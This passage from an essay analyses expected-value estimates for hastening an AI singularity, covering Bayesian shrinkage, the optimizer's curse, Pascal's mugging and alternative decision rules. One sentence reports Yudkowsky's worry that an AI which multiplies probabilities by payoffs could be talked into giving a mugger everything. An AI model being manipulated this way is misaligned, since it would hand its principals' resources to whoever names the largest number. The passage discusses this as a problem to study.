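Converting back gives a median of about one life per $600. The adjusted variance is 0.8, so the standard deviation is still almost 0.9 orders of magnitude.

Expected value, however, depends on the mean, which is about one life per $70. Suppose a project is equally likely to save one life per $60 or one per $6,000. The midpoint on a log scale is one life per $600, but the average number of lives per dollar is (1/60 + 1/6,000) / 2, or one life per $119, because the good case raises the average much more than the bad case lowers it. For Salamon's estimate, the mean is 10^(1.15 × 0.8) ≈ 8.3 times the median, and the project has only about a 15% chance of doing at least as well as the mean.

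Before the adjustment, the project looked 40,000 times as good as a charity that reliably saves a life for $5,000. Afterwards it still looks about 70 times as good to anyone who maximizes expected lives, so the formula doesn't always support Karnofsky's preference for charities with strong evidence. Some of the remaining advantage comes from the prior. Its mean of one life per $350 implies that the average speculative project is 14 times as good as a top charity, which is hard to believe.

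The spread of the prior makes an enormous difference:

| Spread of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Weight on Salamon's estimate | Median cost per life | Cost per life at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | $2,700 | $1,400 |
| 1 | 20% | $600 | $70 |
| 2 | 50% | $25 | 12 cents |

In the last row, the mean is back at eight lives per dollar, as if there had been no adjustment at all.

The prior median matters too. If the median project of its kind saves one life per $1 million, and the spread is one order of magnitude, the project is only as good as the $5,000 charity. That median doesn't seem too pessimistic for research organizations that hope to prevent a disaster decades away.

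### Why rare, very good projects matter so much

A normal distribution on a log scale makes extreme successes very rare. Under the original prior, only about one project in 480,000 saves eight lives per dollar, so a claim to have found one is much more likely to be mistaken than true.

A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme results a higher probability, so it shrinks a large estimate less. Suppose 99% of projects follow the original prior, and the other 1% come from a group with the same median but twice the spread. About one project in 9,000 then saves at least eight lives per dollar. After the adjustment for Salamon's estimate, the cost per life at the median hardly changes (from $600 to about $580), but at the mean it falls from $70 to about $6.50. Roughly nine tenths of the expected value comes from a chance of less than 2% that the project belongs to the group with the wider spread.

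Nobody has enough data on attempts to save the world to say which prior is right. Ord pointed out that even for ordinary health programs, a bell curve on a log scale doesn't fit at either end, because some programs do harm and others save so much money that they cost almost nothing per life saved.

### The optimizer's curse

People looking for the best use of their money have another reason to distrust the highest estimate. If you choose the option with the highest estimated value, you will usually be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect, the "optimizer's curse", in 2006.

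Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute by 2012, explains the result in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* with an example in which several options are all worth zero. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and you choose an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates averages 0.85, and the highest of ten averages 1.54.

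The effect is large when estimates are as uncertain as they are in this field. Suppose that 60 projects each save one life per $5,000, and that someone estimates the value of each with a spread of two orders of magnitude. Even if the estimator is neither dishonest nor optimistic, the highest estimate will typically be more than eight lives per dollar.

The remedy is to adjust every estimate toward the prior before comparing them. If the prior is right, the top-ranked option will then be as good, on average, as its adjusted estimate. When all the options have the same prior and equally reliable estimates, the adjustment lowers the top estimate but doesn't change which option ranks first. It can change the ranking when a well-tested charity is compared with an option whose estimate is a guess.

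The curse probably affects the case for hastening. Someone who compares hundreds of causes and picks the singularity because it seems to save the most lives has selected for large errors as well as large benefits.

### Who chooses the prior?

If the prior matters this much, a skeptic can dismiss almost any new idea by choosing a narrow prior, and an enthusiast can keep nearly the whole estimate by choosing a wide one. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) makes a similar criticism of the Bayesian remedy. A "wrong-way reduction" replaces a hard problem with one that is at least as hard. Here, to judge how good one project is, a donor has to decide which projects are comparable and how good all of them are.

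In a comment on GiveWell's post, David Barry showed how much the result depends on the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness. He started with a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saved a life for about $100, and assumed that it described one of the best 5% of charities in the field. If the cost of saving a life varied by up to a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, the typical charity would spend $4,500 per life saved. If it varied by only a factor of ten, the typical charity would spend $260. Barry later noticed that he had forgotten to adjust the $100 figure for its own error. Doing so would change these results, but they would still depend on the assumed spread.

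Karnofsky largely accepts that priors are hard to justify. The beer website doesn't explain why it uses ten imaginary reviews, and its rankings changed dramatically when it altered the number. He thinks that writing down a prior for charities would often make it less accurate, so he prefers to rely on intuition and say so openly. Amodei agreed that explicit calculations can be the wrong tool. He compared them to trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth, which is hopeless in practice even though it is possible in principle.

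But giving up the formula doesn't remove the curse. As Coverage Critic notes, informal choices between funding opportunities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post, Jonah S., added that good causes may differ by many factors of ten, and that people often miss such differences when they rely on intuition. He wanted to combine the two methods, using calculations to find the right order of magnitude.

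The best reply to the objection is that nobody can avoid having a prior. Taking an estimate entirely at face value amounts to using an infinitely wide prior. On a log scale, that means believing, before seeing the estimate, that a project is as likely to save about a trillion lives per dollar as about one life per $5,000. Karnofsky also rejects the idea that we know too little to have a useful prior, because everyone has seen how much ordinary actions achieve.

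We can also check priors against experience. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that $200 could save a life, and GiveWell expected the health charity VillageReach to save lives for under $1,000 each. Within a few years GiveWell's figure for another top charity was about $1,600, and it kept rising. Karnofsky reports that the more closely his team examined an estimate, the more unjustified optimism they found. This is a good reason to discount new estimates for health charities, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody will ever be able to check whether a donation prevented extinction.

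### If the money does harm

A log scale also cannot represent harm, because negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm. The calculation therefore assumes that the project does some good, and this matters more for hastening a singularity than for bed nets. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, thought the institute's arguments would make a catastrophe more likely if people accepted them.

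The institute wanted a theory of how to align a superhuman AI. Karnofsky imagined that it had built such an AI and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He preferred AI that works like Google Maps, which displays a good route but leaves the driving to someone else. He thought AI agents, which carry out their own plans, were more dangerous, and that the institute was encouraging their development by concentrating on them.

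Karnofsky also had doubts about the organization itself, and believed that withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. Some supporters said that even an infinitesimal chance that it was right would justify a gift. Karnofsky rejected this, and noted that prominent people at the institute did too. He still considered existential risk a fairly promising area for donors.

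In the replies to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser conceded many of the complaints about past management and described recent improvements. Several people disputed the distinction between tools and agents. One argued that calling a system a tool doesn't make it much easier to design safely. A system administrator said that whenever a program answered questions reliably, he soon let it act on its answers because this saved him work. Companies have since built many AI agents, so he was right about what people would want.

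Karnofsky's verdict on the institute's funding didn't last. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he later ran as chief executive, awarded $500,000 to the institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, despite "strong reservations" about its research. By July 2022 the total had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum. At eight lives per dollar, that money would have saved an expected 118 million people by cutting the risk of extinction about 1.7 percentage points, an effect nobody can verify.

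Hastening a singularity could do harm, so the scale we use to adjust an estimate of its benefit must include negative values. Take the project that saves an expected 3,400 lives, and suppose that the error in this figure has a standard deviation of 8,000 lives. Misjudging the risk of catastrophe by one in a million would be enough to cause an error that large. Suppose also that comparable projects save a net average of zero lives, with a standard deviation of 100. The estimate then gets about 1/6,400 of the weight and the average for comparable projects gets the rest, so the adjusted benefit is about half a life.

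If you initially suspected that such projects lose ten lives on average, the same estimate would move you only to a loss of 9.5. With an estimate this weak, whether you conclude that hastening is good or bad depends on your prior. Arguing about the 3,400 figure is therefore much less useful than arguing about how speeding up AI has usually turned out, though there is little evidence on that either way.

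### Later estimates

More recent calculations often include future people, which makes the numbers far larger. One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the lives saved per hour or dollar spent on reducing existential risk. Like Salamon's estimate, it concerns safety rather than hastening a singularity, but it counts people who would otherwise never exist.

| Scenario | Possible future lives | Lives saved per dollar |
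|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: people stay on Earth | 10^16 | 0.01 |
| Moderate: star travel and digital minds may be possible | 10^52 | 10^36 |
| Optimistic: computers may approach the limits of physics | 10^94 | 10^72 |

The pessimistic case assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for a billion years, with each living for a century. It also assumes that 100,000 people work on existential risk for 1,000 hours a year over the next 10,000 years, and together raise humanity's chance of lasting safety by one percentage point. Finally, it allows a 99% chance that nothing we do affects the distant future. The result is

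10^16 × 0.01 × 0.01 / 10^12 hours = 1 life per hour,

or one life per $100 if an hour of work costs $100.

The essay's estimate includes over a million times as many people as Salamon's but gives only 1/800 as many lives per dollar, mainly because it assumes that safety costs far more. At $100 an hour, the essay's percentage point of safety costs $100 trillion, whereas Salamon's figures imply about $9 million. These amounts differ by a factor of 11 million, and neither has any real evidence behind it.

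The essay warns that all its figures are speculative, that a large share of the work might do harm, and that a particular person's work could be 100,000 times more or less effective than average. Its three scenarios differ by 74 orders of magnitude. The moderate estimate is a trillion trillion trillion lives per dollar. If we treat it as having a spread of 37 orders of magnitude, and start from the prior of one life per $5,000, the adjusted median is one life per $4,700, an improvement of about 7%.

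## Pascal's mugging and whether this argument is a case of it

A dollar would be worth giving even if it had only a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of saving a trillion trillion trillion lives. Many people suspect a trick in arguments like this. The trick is usually called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous finite payoff dominates an expected-value calculation. People often object to AI safety work on these grounds, and they could equally object to hastening a singularity.

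### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for huge numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) of about 7.6 trillion threes. The fourth arrow makes the number vastly larger again.

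The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a common way of assigning probabilities doesn't make his story unlikely enough to offset the number of lives he promises. It gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. Complicated stories therefore start out improbable, but a huge number can have a short description. Changing a promise of 10^10 lives to one of 10^10^10 adds three characters. At eight bits per character, the story becomes about 17 million times less likely, while the number of lives grows from ten billion to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

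The problem extends to every decision, because any act has some minute chance of affecting such enormous numbers of people. Each larger scenario can add more to the expected value than the one before. The sum then doesn't converge, so it can't be used to rank acts unless there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Yudkowsky was mainly worried that an AI built to multiply probabilities by payoffs might give the mugger everything, whereas a person would refuse.

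### Bostrom's version, and Pascal's own wager

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue between the mugger and Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come back tomorrow with double the money if Pascal hands over his wallet now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000. When the mugger raises his offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal finds the promise harder to believe because he doubts that the mugger has that much.

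The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected gain is

10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal pays.

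Pascal's mistake was arguably to accept the same probability for every promise of magic, whatever its size. He had already noticed that bigger promises of money were less credible, and if he had applied this to magic, the mugger couldn't have won simply by naming a bigger number. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) complained that Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the real problem, since he would readily put the chance of meeting such a magician below one in 10^18. His own version uses a number so large that it is hard to justify any probability small enough to offset it.

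Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward, so it is worthwhile at any probability above zero. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the standard reply that many religions promise heaven to their own believers and hell to everyone else, and there might even be a God who punishes believers. The infinite payoff also makes it impossible to compare these options, because half of infinity and a billionth of infinity are both infinite. This second objection doesn't apply to the mugger, who promises only finite rewards.

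A similar objection is that the mugger might kill the people because you paid. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post suggested that this possibility cancels out the possibility that paying saves them, but another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even if paying is only a billionth of a billionth more likely to save the people than to kill them, a large enough number of people will still outweigh five dollars.

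### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to keep the payoff from growing faster than its probability shrinks. Few people can control the fate of a vast number of others, so any claim to be one of them should start with a very low probability. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Suppose at most ten people can share control of an event, and at most ten events can decide a person's fate. Then a person chosen at random has at most a 100/N chance of controlling the fate of N people. Multiplying this by N lives gives at most 100 expected lives, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

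The leverage penalty alone isn't quite enough to justify refusing the mugger. If the probability that he will save N lives is exactly 1/N, paying him five dollars saves one expected life, which is far cheaper than the best global health charities. Yudkowsky also imagines haggling the mugger down to a penny for N/500 lives, which under the same penalty still saves one expected life. He therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complicated stories.

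Yudkowsky's main objection in 2013 was that evidence might never overcome such a prior. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googolplex of people (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) and you refuse. He then tears open the sky in front of everybody in the street. If your prior was one in a googolplex, you still can't believe him, because you would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence. A century of eyesight at a million bits per second provides about 3 × 10^15. Yudkowsky calls someone in this position a Pascal's Muggle, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books.

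The same prior would rule out some discoveries in physics. If a colleague found simple equations that explained dark energy perfectly but implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants, you would have to reject the equations because, if they were true, people alive today could affect the fate of too many others.

Yudkowsky offered two partial answers. One is to give the mugger's claim to save N lives a starting probability of 1/N, so that the two numbers cancel. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, it raises that probability to 10^9/N. The expected number of lives saved is then a billion, so you pay. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on how many lives the mugger mentions. Yudkowsky was still uneasy, because you would be paying while almost certain that it did no good.

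Yudkowsky prefers to reconsider the prior itself. If you gave something a probability of 10^−100 and then saw strong evidence for it, you probably made a mistake earlier, and you shouldn't just raise the figure to 10^−90. This breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, but Yudkowsky thinks that is acceptable for people who can't work out everything their beliefs imply. The evidence has to be real, so imagining the sky opening because a mugger asks you to doesn't count. Yudkowsky didn't think he had solved the problem, and later called it "wide open".

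The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in 2017 that the leverage penalty distorts people's beliefs to stop them from acting foolishly. He too would refuse at first and pay after the sky opened, but for different reasons. He would refuse because paying people for naming large numbers encourages them to do it, and he would pay later because someone who can tear open the sky has no need to lie for five dollars.

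A reader objected that a few more swindlers matter little compared with even a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives. Mowshowitz replied partly that his probability of meeting an honest mugger was low enough to ignore, which reintroduces something much like the penalty. His advice works better when the numbers are merely large. He would give more weight to a number he could check than to one someone made up for a charity's pamphlet.

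### Planning for bad estimates

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend warns Pascal that a gang is now robbing people who maximize expected value, and urges him to plan for his own mistakes. Nobody can judge such small probabilities accurately, and mistaking 10^−19 for 10^−16 makes a bad deal look good.

In the simplest case, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, but Pascal can't tell which are which. The true chance for any mugger he meets is therefore the average, about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and promises enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 days.

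| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Expected value at the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 0.75 days |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 7,500 days |

Pascal's wallet is worth one day, so he should refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. This strange result arises because the mugger promises more when Pascal's estimate of his honesty is lower, even though that estimate contains no information. Planning ahead wouldn't stop Pascal from paying Bostrom's mugger, since an offer that looked worth 100 days would still be worth 50.

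Russell also considers a case where the estimates contain some information. Pascal's prior for a mugger's honesty is a bell curve on a log scale, centered on 10^−16 with a spread of two orders of magnitude, and the errors in his estimates have a spread of three. Russell calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225. This seems to be a slip, because expected value depends on the adjusted mean, which is about 2.6 × 10^−12, and not on the adjusted median, which is about 2 × 10^−15. Pascal should therefore more than double his estimate. He should lower only estimates above about 4 × 10^−12, the mean of his prior.

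Russell points out that any such correction is finite, so a large enough promise will always overcome it. His characters then imagine people of the future choosing between nets that ward off deadly fevers and magical machines that might help far more people. They face honest uncertainty instead of a swindler who adjusts the payoff to suit their answers, and they can at least hope to learn how their estimates tend to go wrong.

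### Small contributions and unlikely stories

A person's chance of making a difference can be small because many others contribute to the same result. In an election with 10 million voters, one vote might have a one-in-10-million chance of being decisive. If the better government is worth $100 to each of 10 million people, that vote is worth an expected $100.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives voting and airline safety as examples. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse for engine failures, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. The essay suggests treating risks of one in a million or more as ordinary.

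By contrast, the chance that paying the mugger will save anyone is small because his whole story is improbable. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky explains that when a large effort has a serious chance of success, each extra dollar can add only very little to that chance. He accepts the comparison with Pascal only when the entire route to success is improbable. One way to distinguish the two cases is to imagine that everyone contributes. Ten million people voting together choose a government, while 10 million people each paying a mugger would probably save nobody.

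In a comment on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a reader named Richard argued that the source of a probability matters as well as its size. If good astronomical data showed that a new asteroid survey had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would take the expected-value calculation at face value. He would compare a case to Pascal's mugging only if its probability was both tiny and more or less made up.

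### Where the hastening argument belongs

When we count only people alive today, the argument for hastening a singularity is not a Pascal's mugging, because the payoff is too small. A singularity could save at most 8.2 billion of them. If a skeptic gives it the same one-in-10-quadrillion chance that Pascal gave his mugger, the expected number of lives saved is less than one millionth. For one person, a promise of 1,400 more years at those odds is an expected gain of about four millionths of a second. This reasoning fails for someone who sets no limit on how long people might live, because the payoff could then be as large as the nearly three quadrillion years that tempted Pascal.

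Counting future people brings the argument closer to a Pascal's mugging. If each second of delay loses 10^29 lives, a one-in-10^20 chance of settling the stars a second earlier is worth a billion lives in expectation. Anyone persuaded by this is relying almost entirely on the size of the payoff. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of reaching the stars is in a different position, because they are giving an ordinary probability to an enormous outcome.

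Yudkowsky argues that even a future containing 10^80 centuries of life causes no special problem. Under the leverage penalty, the prior probability that you are one of the early humans whose actions could affect it all is about one in 10^68. But 226 bits of evidence can overcome that, and looking around the room gives you far more. This is a good answer to the objection that nobody could be so important. However, that evidence shows only that you live early in history, not whether your work would make the future better.

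The argument becomes a case of Pascal's mugging again if we keep adding larger scenarios. One set of estimates for the number of possible future lives ran from 10^16 to 10^94, with a middle figure of 10^52. A one-in-10^40 chance of the highest figure has 100 times the expected value of the middle figure for certain. The total would then depend almost entirely on the scenario with the least support.

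A single donation is more like a vote. Suppose that companies are spending $1 trillion a year on AI as they approach superintelligence, and that only money limits their speed. An extra $100 brings superintelligence forward by a ten-billionth of a year, or about three thousandths of a second. About 0.006 people die in that time, so the donation saves lives at $16,000 each if everything goes well, or about $80,000 each if we apply the earlier 20% chance that the transition happens, goes well and soon ends most deaths. Leaving aside any harm, this is an ordinary charitable calculation with a rather poor result. Giving the $100 to a stranger who says that he alone knows how to build superintelligence would be closer to a mugging.

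The comparison with voting is imperfect because the chance of a close election can be estimated from past elections, but there have been no past singularities to use in the same way. The donor's share of the effort may be fairly clear, but the chance that the effort succeeds remains a guess.

### Who chooses the probability?

Yudkowsky came to regret inventing the term "Pascal's mugging" because people began using it for any appeal with high stakes. His 2009 essay *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* uses the example of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Someone says it could provide a thousand extra years of life. A listener realizes that this benefit would justify the cost even at a tiny probability, and then assumes that the probability must be tiny, although a large benefit doesn't by itself make something unlikely.

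In the comments on *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, a supporter of cryonics multiplied four guesses to estimate its chance of success at about 5%. Others pointed out that he had left out sudden or violent deaths that damage the brain. One reader put these at more than half of deaths in his own age group, which would lower the estimate to about 2%, still far above one in 10 quadrillion.

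Skeptics can invent probabilities too. The physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility", and explained that he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky suspects that Fermi had no real basis for the figure and would have said 1% if he had anticipated Rabi's reply.

Believers can also choose a probability that suits their conclusion. In a discussion headed *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, a critic answered Yudkowsky that a finite wager works only if the probability is high enough, so the mistake may be setting the probability too high. If a gamble costs c and might pay V, it is worth taking whenever the probability is above c/V. This threshold falls as V grows, which makes it easier to choose a probability that justifies the gamble.

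This problem is much worse when we count future people. Suppose a $1 million project would hasten the singularity by a day if it succeeded, and the same money could reliably save 200 lives elsewhere. The table shows how likely success must be for the project to match those 200 lives in expectation, ignoring any harm it might do.

| Who counts | Lives gained from one day | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
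| People alive today | 170,000 | 1 in 850 |
| Future biological people | 9 × 10^17 | 2 in 10^16 |
| Future simulated minds | 9 × 10^33 | 2 in 10^32 |

If we count the people alive today, the result depends on whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000, and evidence might help settle that. But once we count simulated minds, the project looks worthwhile at almost any probability a person would think of, so estimating the probability hardly matters. Mowshowitz's warning applies to this second calculation, because anyone who wants funding can gain by describing a larger future.

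In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". He quotes the argument that even if you are 99% sure of a view on which the stakes are low, a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. The arithmetic is correct. If an act is worth 1 on the low-stakes view and 1 million on the high-stakes view, its expected value is about 10,000.

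Thorstad objects that a strong and implausible claim needs extensive argument before it deserves a probability of even 1%. The disputed claim was that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be safe for a very long time if it survives. A defender replied that the 1% was only an illustration, and that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible. This reply answers the complaint about the arithmetic, but anyone who wants to spend money based on the 1% still has to justify that figure.

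### When the payoff could go either way

Hastening a singularity might also destroy the future it was supposed to bring closer. There are good reasons to think that rushing AI could cause a catastrophe, especially if it leaves less time for safety work, whereas in Pascal's mugging nobody has a particular reason to think that paying the mugger will make him kill people. We therefore can't assume that the good and bad possibilities of hastening a singularity cancel out.

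For future people, the break-even risk for hastening the singularity by a day was about one in 365 billion, however many people the future might hold. The real added risk could be far higher. If a year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by just 0.01 percentage points, losing a day of it adds a risk of about one in 4 million, 100,000 times the break-even level. Unless waiting carries similar dangers, someone moved by the astronomical number of possible future lives should want to slow down.

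For people alive today, the break-even risk was about 0.3 percentage points for a year of hastening. Researchers still find it hard to tell whether a year of safety work reduces risk by that much, but they can at least look for evidence of an effect that size.

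## Decision rules for small chances of very large payoffs

Someone can accept every number in Pascal's mugging and still refuse to pay, by rejecting the rule that multiplies the numbers together. Philosophers have proposed several other rules, and the easiest way to compare them is to apply each to the same choice:

- Save 1,000 people for certain.
- Take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^13 (ten trillion) people.

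Suppose someone must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a gamble with a 10^−9 chance of saving 10^13 people. The gamble's expected value is 10^−9 × 10^13 = 10,000 lives, ten times that of the certain rescue, so anyone who maximizes expected value will take it. They will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people they could have rescued will die.

Fanaticism is the thesis that any nonzero chance of a payoff is better than a given sure good if the payoff is large enough. A fanatic might turn down this particular gamble, but would take it if the payoff were big enough.

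### Putting a ceiling on value

One way to avoid fanaticism is to say that the value of saving lives approaches a limit. Economists call this bounded utility. A simple example is

u(N) = 1 − e^(−N/10^10),

where N is the number of people saved. Utility is almost proportional to N when N is small, reaches 63% of its limit at ten billion people, and hardly rises after that. In our choice,

certain rescue: 1 − e^(−0.0000001) ≈ 10^−7

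gamble: 10^−9 × (1 − e^(−1,000)) ≈ 10^−9.

The certain rescue is 100 times better. At these odds, no payoff, however large, is worth more than saving ten people for certain. But this result depends on the 10^10 in the formula, and I know of no principled way to choose that number. If it were above about 10^12, the gamble would be better.

With a ceiling on utility, extra lives add almost nothing once the number saved is very large. Under this formula, saving ten trillion people instead of 100 billion adds only as much utility as saving the first 454,000. The philosopher Petra Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that bounded utility can also favor options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide whether all eight billion people live or die. The formula gives this an expected utility of 0.28. If a lottery instead chose exactly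 49% of them to survive, the utility would be 0.32, even though each person's chance of survival would fall from 50% to 49%.

### Ignoring very small chances

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of this idea. If the threshold is one in a million, our gamble is worth 0 × 10^13 = 0 lives and the certain rescue is the better choice, but a threshold of one in a trillion leaves the gamble's value unchanged.

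The simple version of this rule depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the certain rescue of 1,000 people could happen in two million equally likely ways, which differ only in the order in which people reach safety. Each has a probability of one in two million, so under the rule we would ignore them all and give the rescue no value.

The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, repair this by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. They call this tail discounting. Splitting the rescue into two million equally good versions then makes no difference. But the threshold still creates a cliff. If our gamble had a chance of 0.9 in a million, it would count for nothing. At 1.1 in a million, the part above the threshold would count, and the gamble would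 be worth

0.1 in a million × 10^13 = 1 million lives.

A person would therefore refuse the first gamble to save a single stranger, and give up nearly a million strangers for the second.

Smith argues for a threshold on the grounds that nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, so any sensible rule must allow a margin of error around zero. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replies that the threshold would then need a margin too. If we may ignore probabilities below one in a million, we may also ignore those below two in a million, then three, and so on until we may ignore everything. He also notes that Smith seems to prefer a flexible threshold. In a gamble with finitely many outcomes, that threshold lies below the probability of the least likely outcome, so it wouldn't rule out our gamble.

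### When many people face the same choice

Monton argues that expected value is a good guide only for someone who can repeat a gamble many times, and that people live only once. Wilkinson replies that this may be fair when people choose for themselves, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people.

Suppose three billion people each face our choice, and their gambles are independent. If all of them follow the threshold rule, they save three trillion people in total. If all of them gamble, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, which saves at least ten trillion. The threshold rule seems prudent to each person, but by following it they together turn down a result that was very likely to be better.

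Kosonen calls conflicts of this kind "Each-We Dilemmas". One possible answer is to ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference, rather than whether each member does. This raises other problems, such as deciding who belongs to the group. The 10^10 version of bounded utility avoids the conflict in this example, because three trillion lives are so close to the ceiling that the group, like each member, should take the certain rescue.

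Wilkinson's reply gets weaker as the chance of winning shrinks, because there may never be enough people for anyone to win the gamble. Kosonen imagines Satan offering Pascal a toss of a heavily biased coin every 50 years. Heads brings bliss on a vast number of planets, and tails brings 50 years of torture for everyone on Earth. Pascal can accept 20 million times before the Earth becomes uninhabitable and still have less than a one-in-a-googolplex chance of ever seeing heads. In this case, always maximizing expected value is almost certain to be disastrous, even in the long run.

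### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps every outcome in the calculation but lets a cautious person give the worse ones additional weight. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, uses a function r that rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. The value of an option is

the sum over outcomes x of [r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x)] × u(x).

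For a chance p of saving N people, and otherwise nobody, this is simply r(p) × u(N). If every life counts equally and r(p) = p², our gamble is worth

(10^−9)² × 10^13 = 0.00001 lives,

and the certain rescue wins easily.

Squaring probabilities also has a large effect on ordinary decisions. A person who did it would rather save 1,000 people for certain than toss a coin to save 3,900. Someone who used a much milder function, r(p) = p^1.12, would still reject our gamble, valuing it at about 830 lives, but would choose a coin toss to save 2,200 people over saving 1,000 for certain.

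But neither function gets rid of fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, r(p) × u(N) can still grow without limit unless utility is bounded. With r(p) = p², the gamble ranks higher once the payoff exceeds 10^21 lives. With the milder function, about 1.2 × 10^13 lives is enough, only 20% more than the original offer.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every rule for comparing gambles faces a version of this problem. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with a 99.9% chance of working, then one for 100 years with a 99.8% chance, and so on. Each trade seems excellent, because it multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a chance of working below one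 in 10^21, and dies that night.

We can start the same sequence with 1,000 people saved for certain. After about 20,700 trades, the chance of saving anybody has fallen to one in a billion. There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse some trade along the way, even though a larger payoff at that step would never change your mind. They call this timidity.
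- Hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

| Rule | Certain rescue | Our gamble | First trade refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1,000 lives | 10,000 lives | none |
| Bounded utility, limit scale 10^10 | 10^−7 | 10^−9 | 9th |
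| Threshold of one in a million | 1,000 lives | 0 | 13,809th |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1,000 lives | 0.00001 lives | none |

Someone with bounded utility refuses surprisingly early, at the ninth trade, which would exchange a 99.2% chance of saving 100 billion people for a 99.1% chance of saving a trillion. Most people who dislike our gamble would probably accept that trade.

Timidity also makes choices depend on places that nobody can affect. Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to be empty or to hold a trillion happy people. Project A creates another trillion happy people here if that galaxy is full, so it has a 50% chance of success. Project B has a one-in-a-million chance of creating 100 people, and can succeed only if the galaxy is empty. If the ceiling applies to everyone in the universe, our formula favors B, because A adds people only when the total is already close to the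 ceiling.

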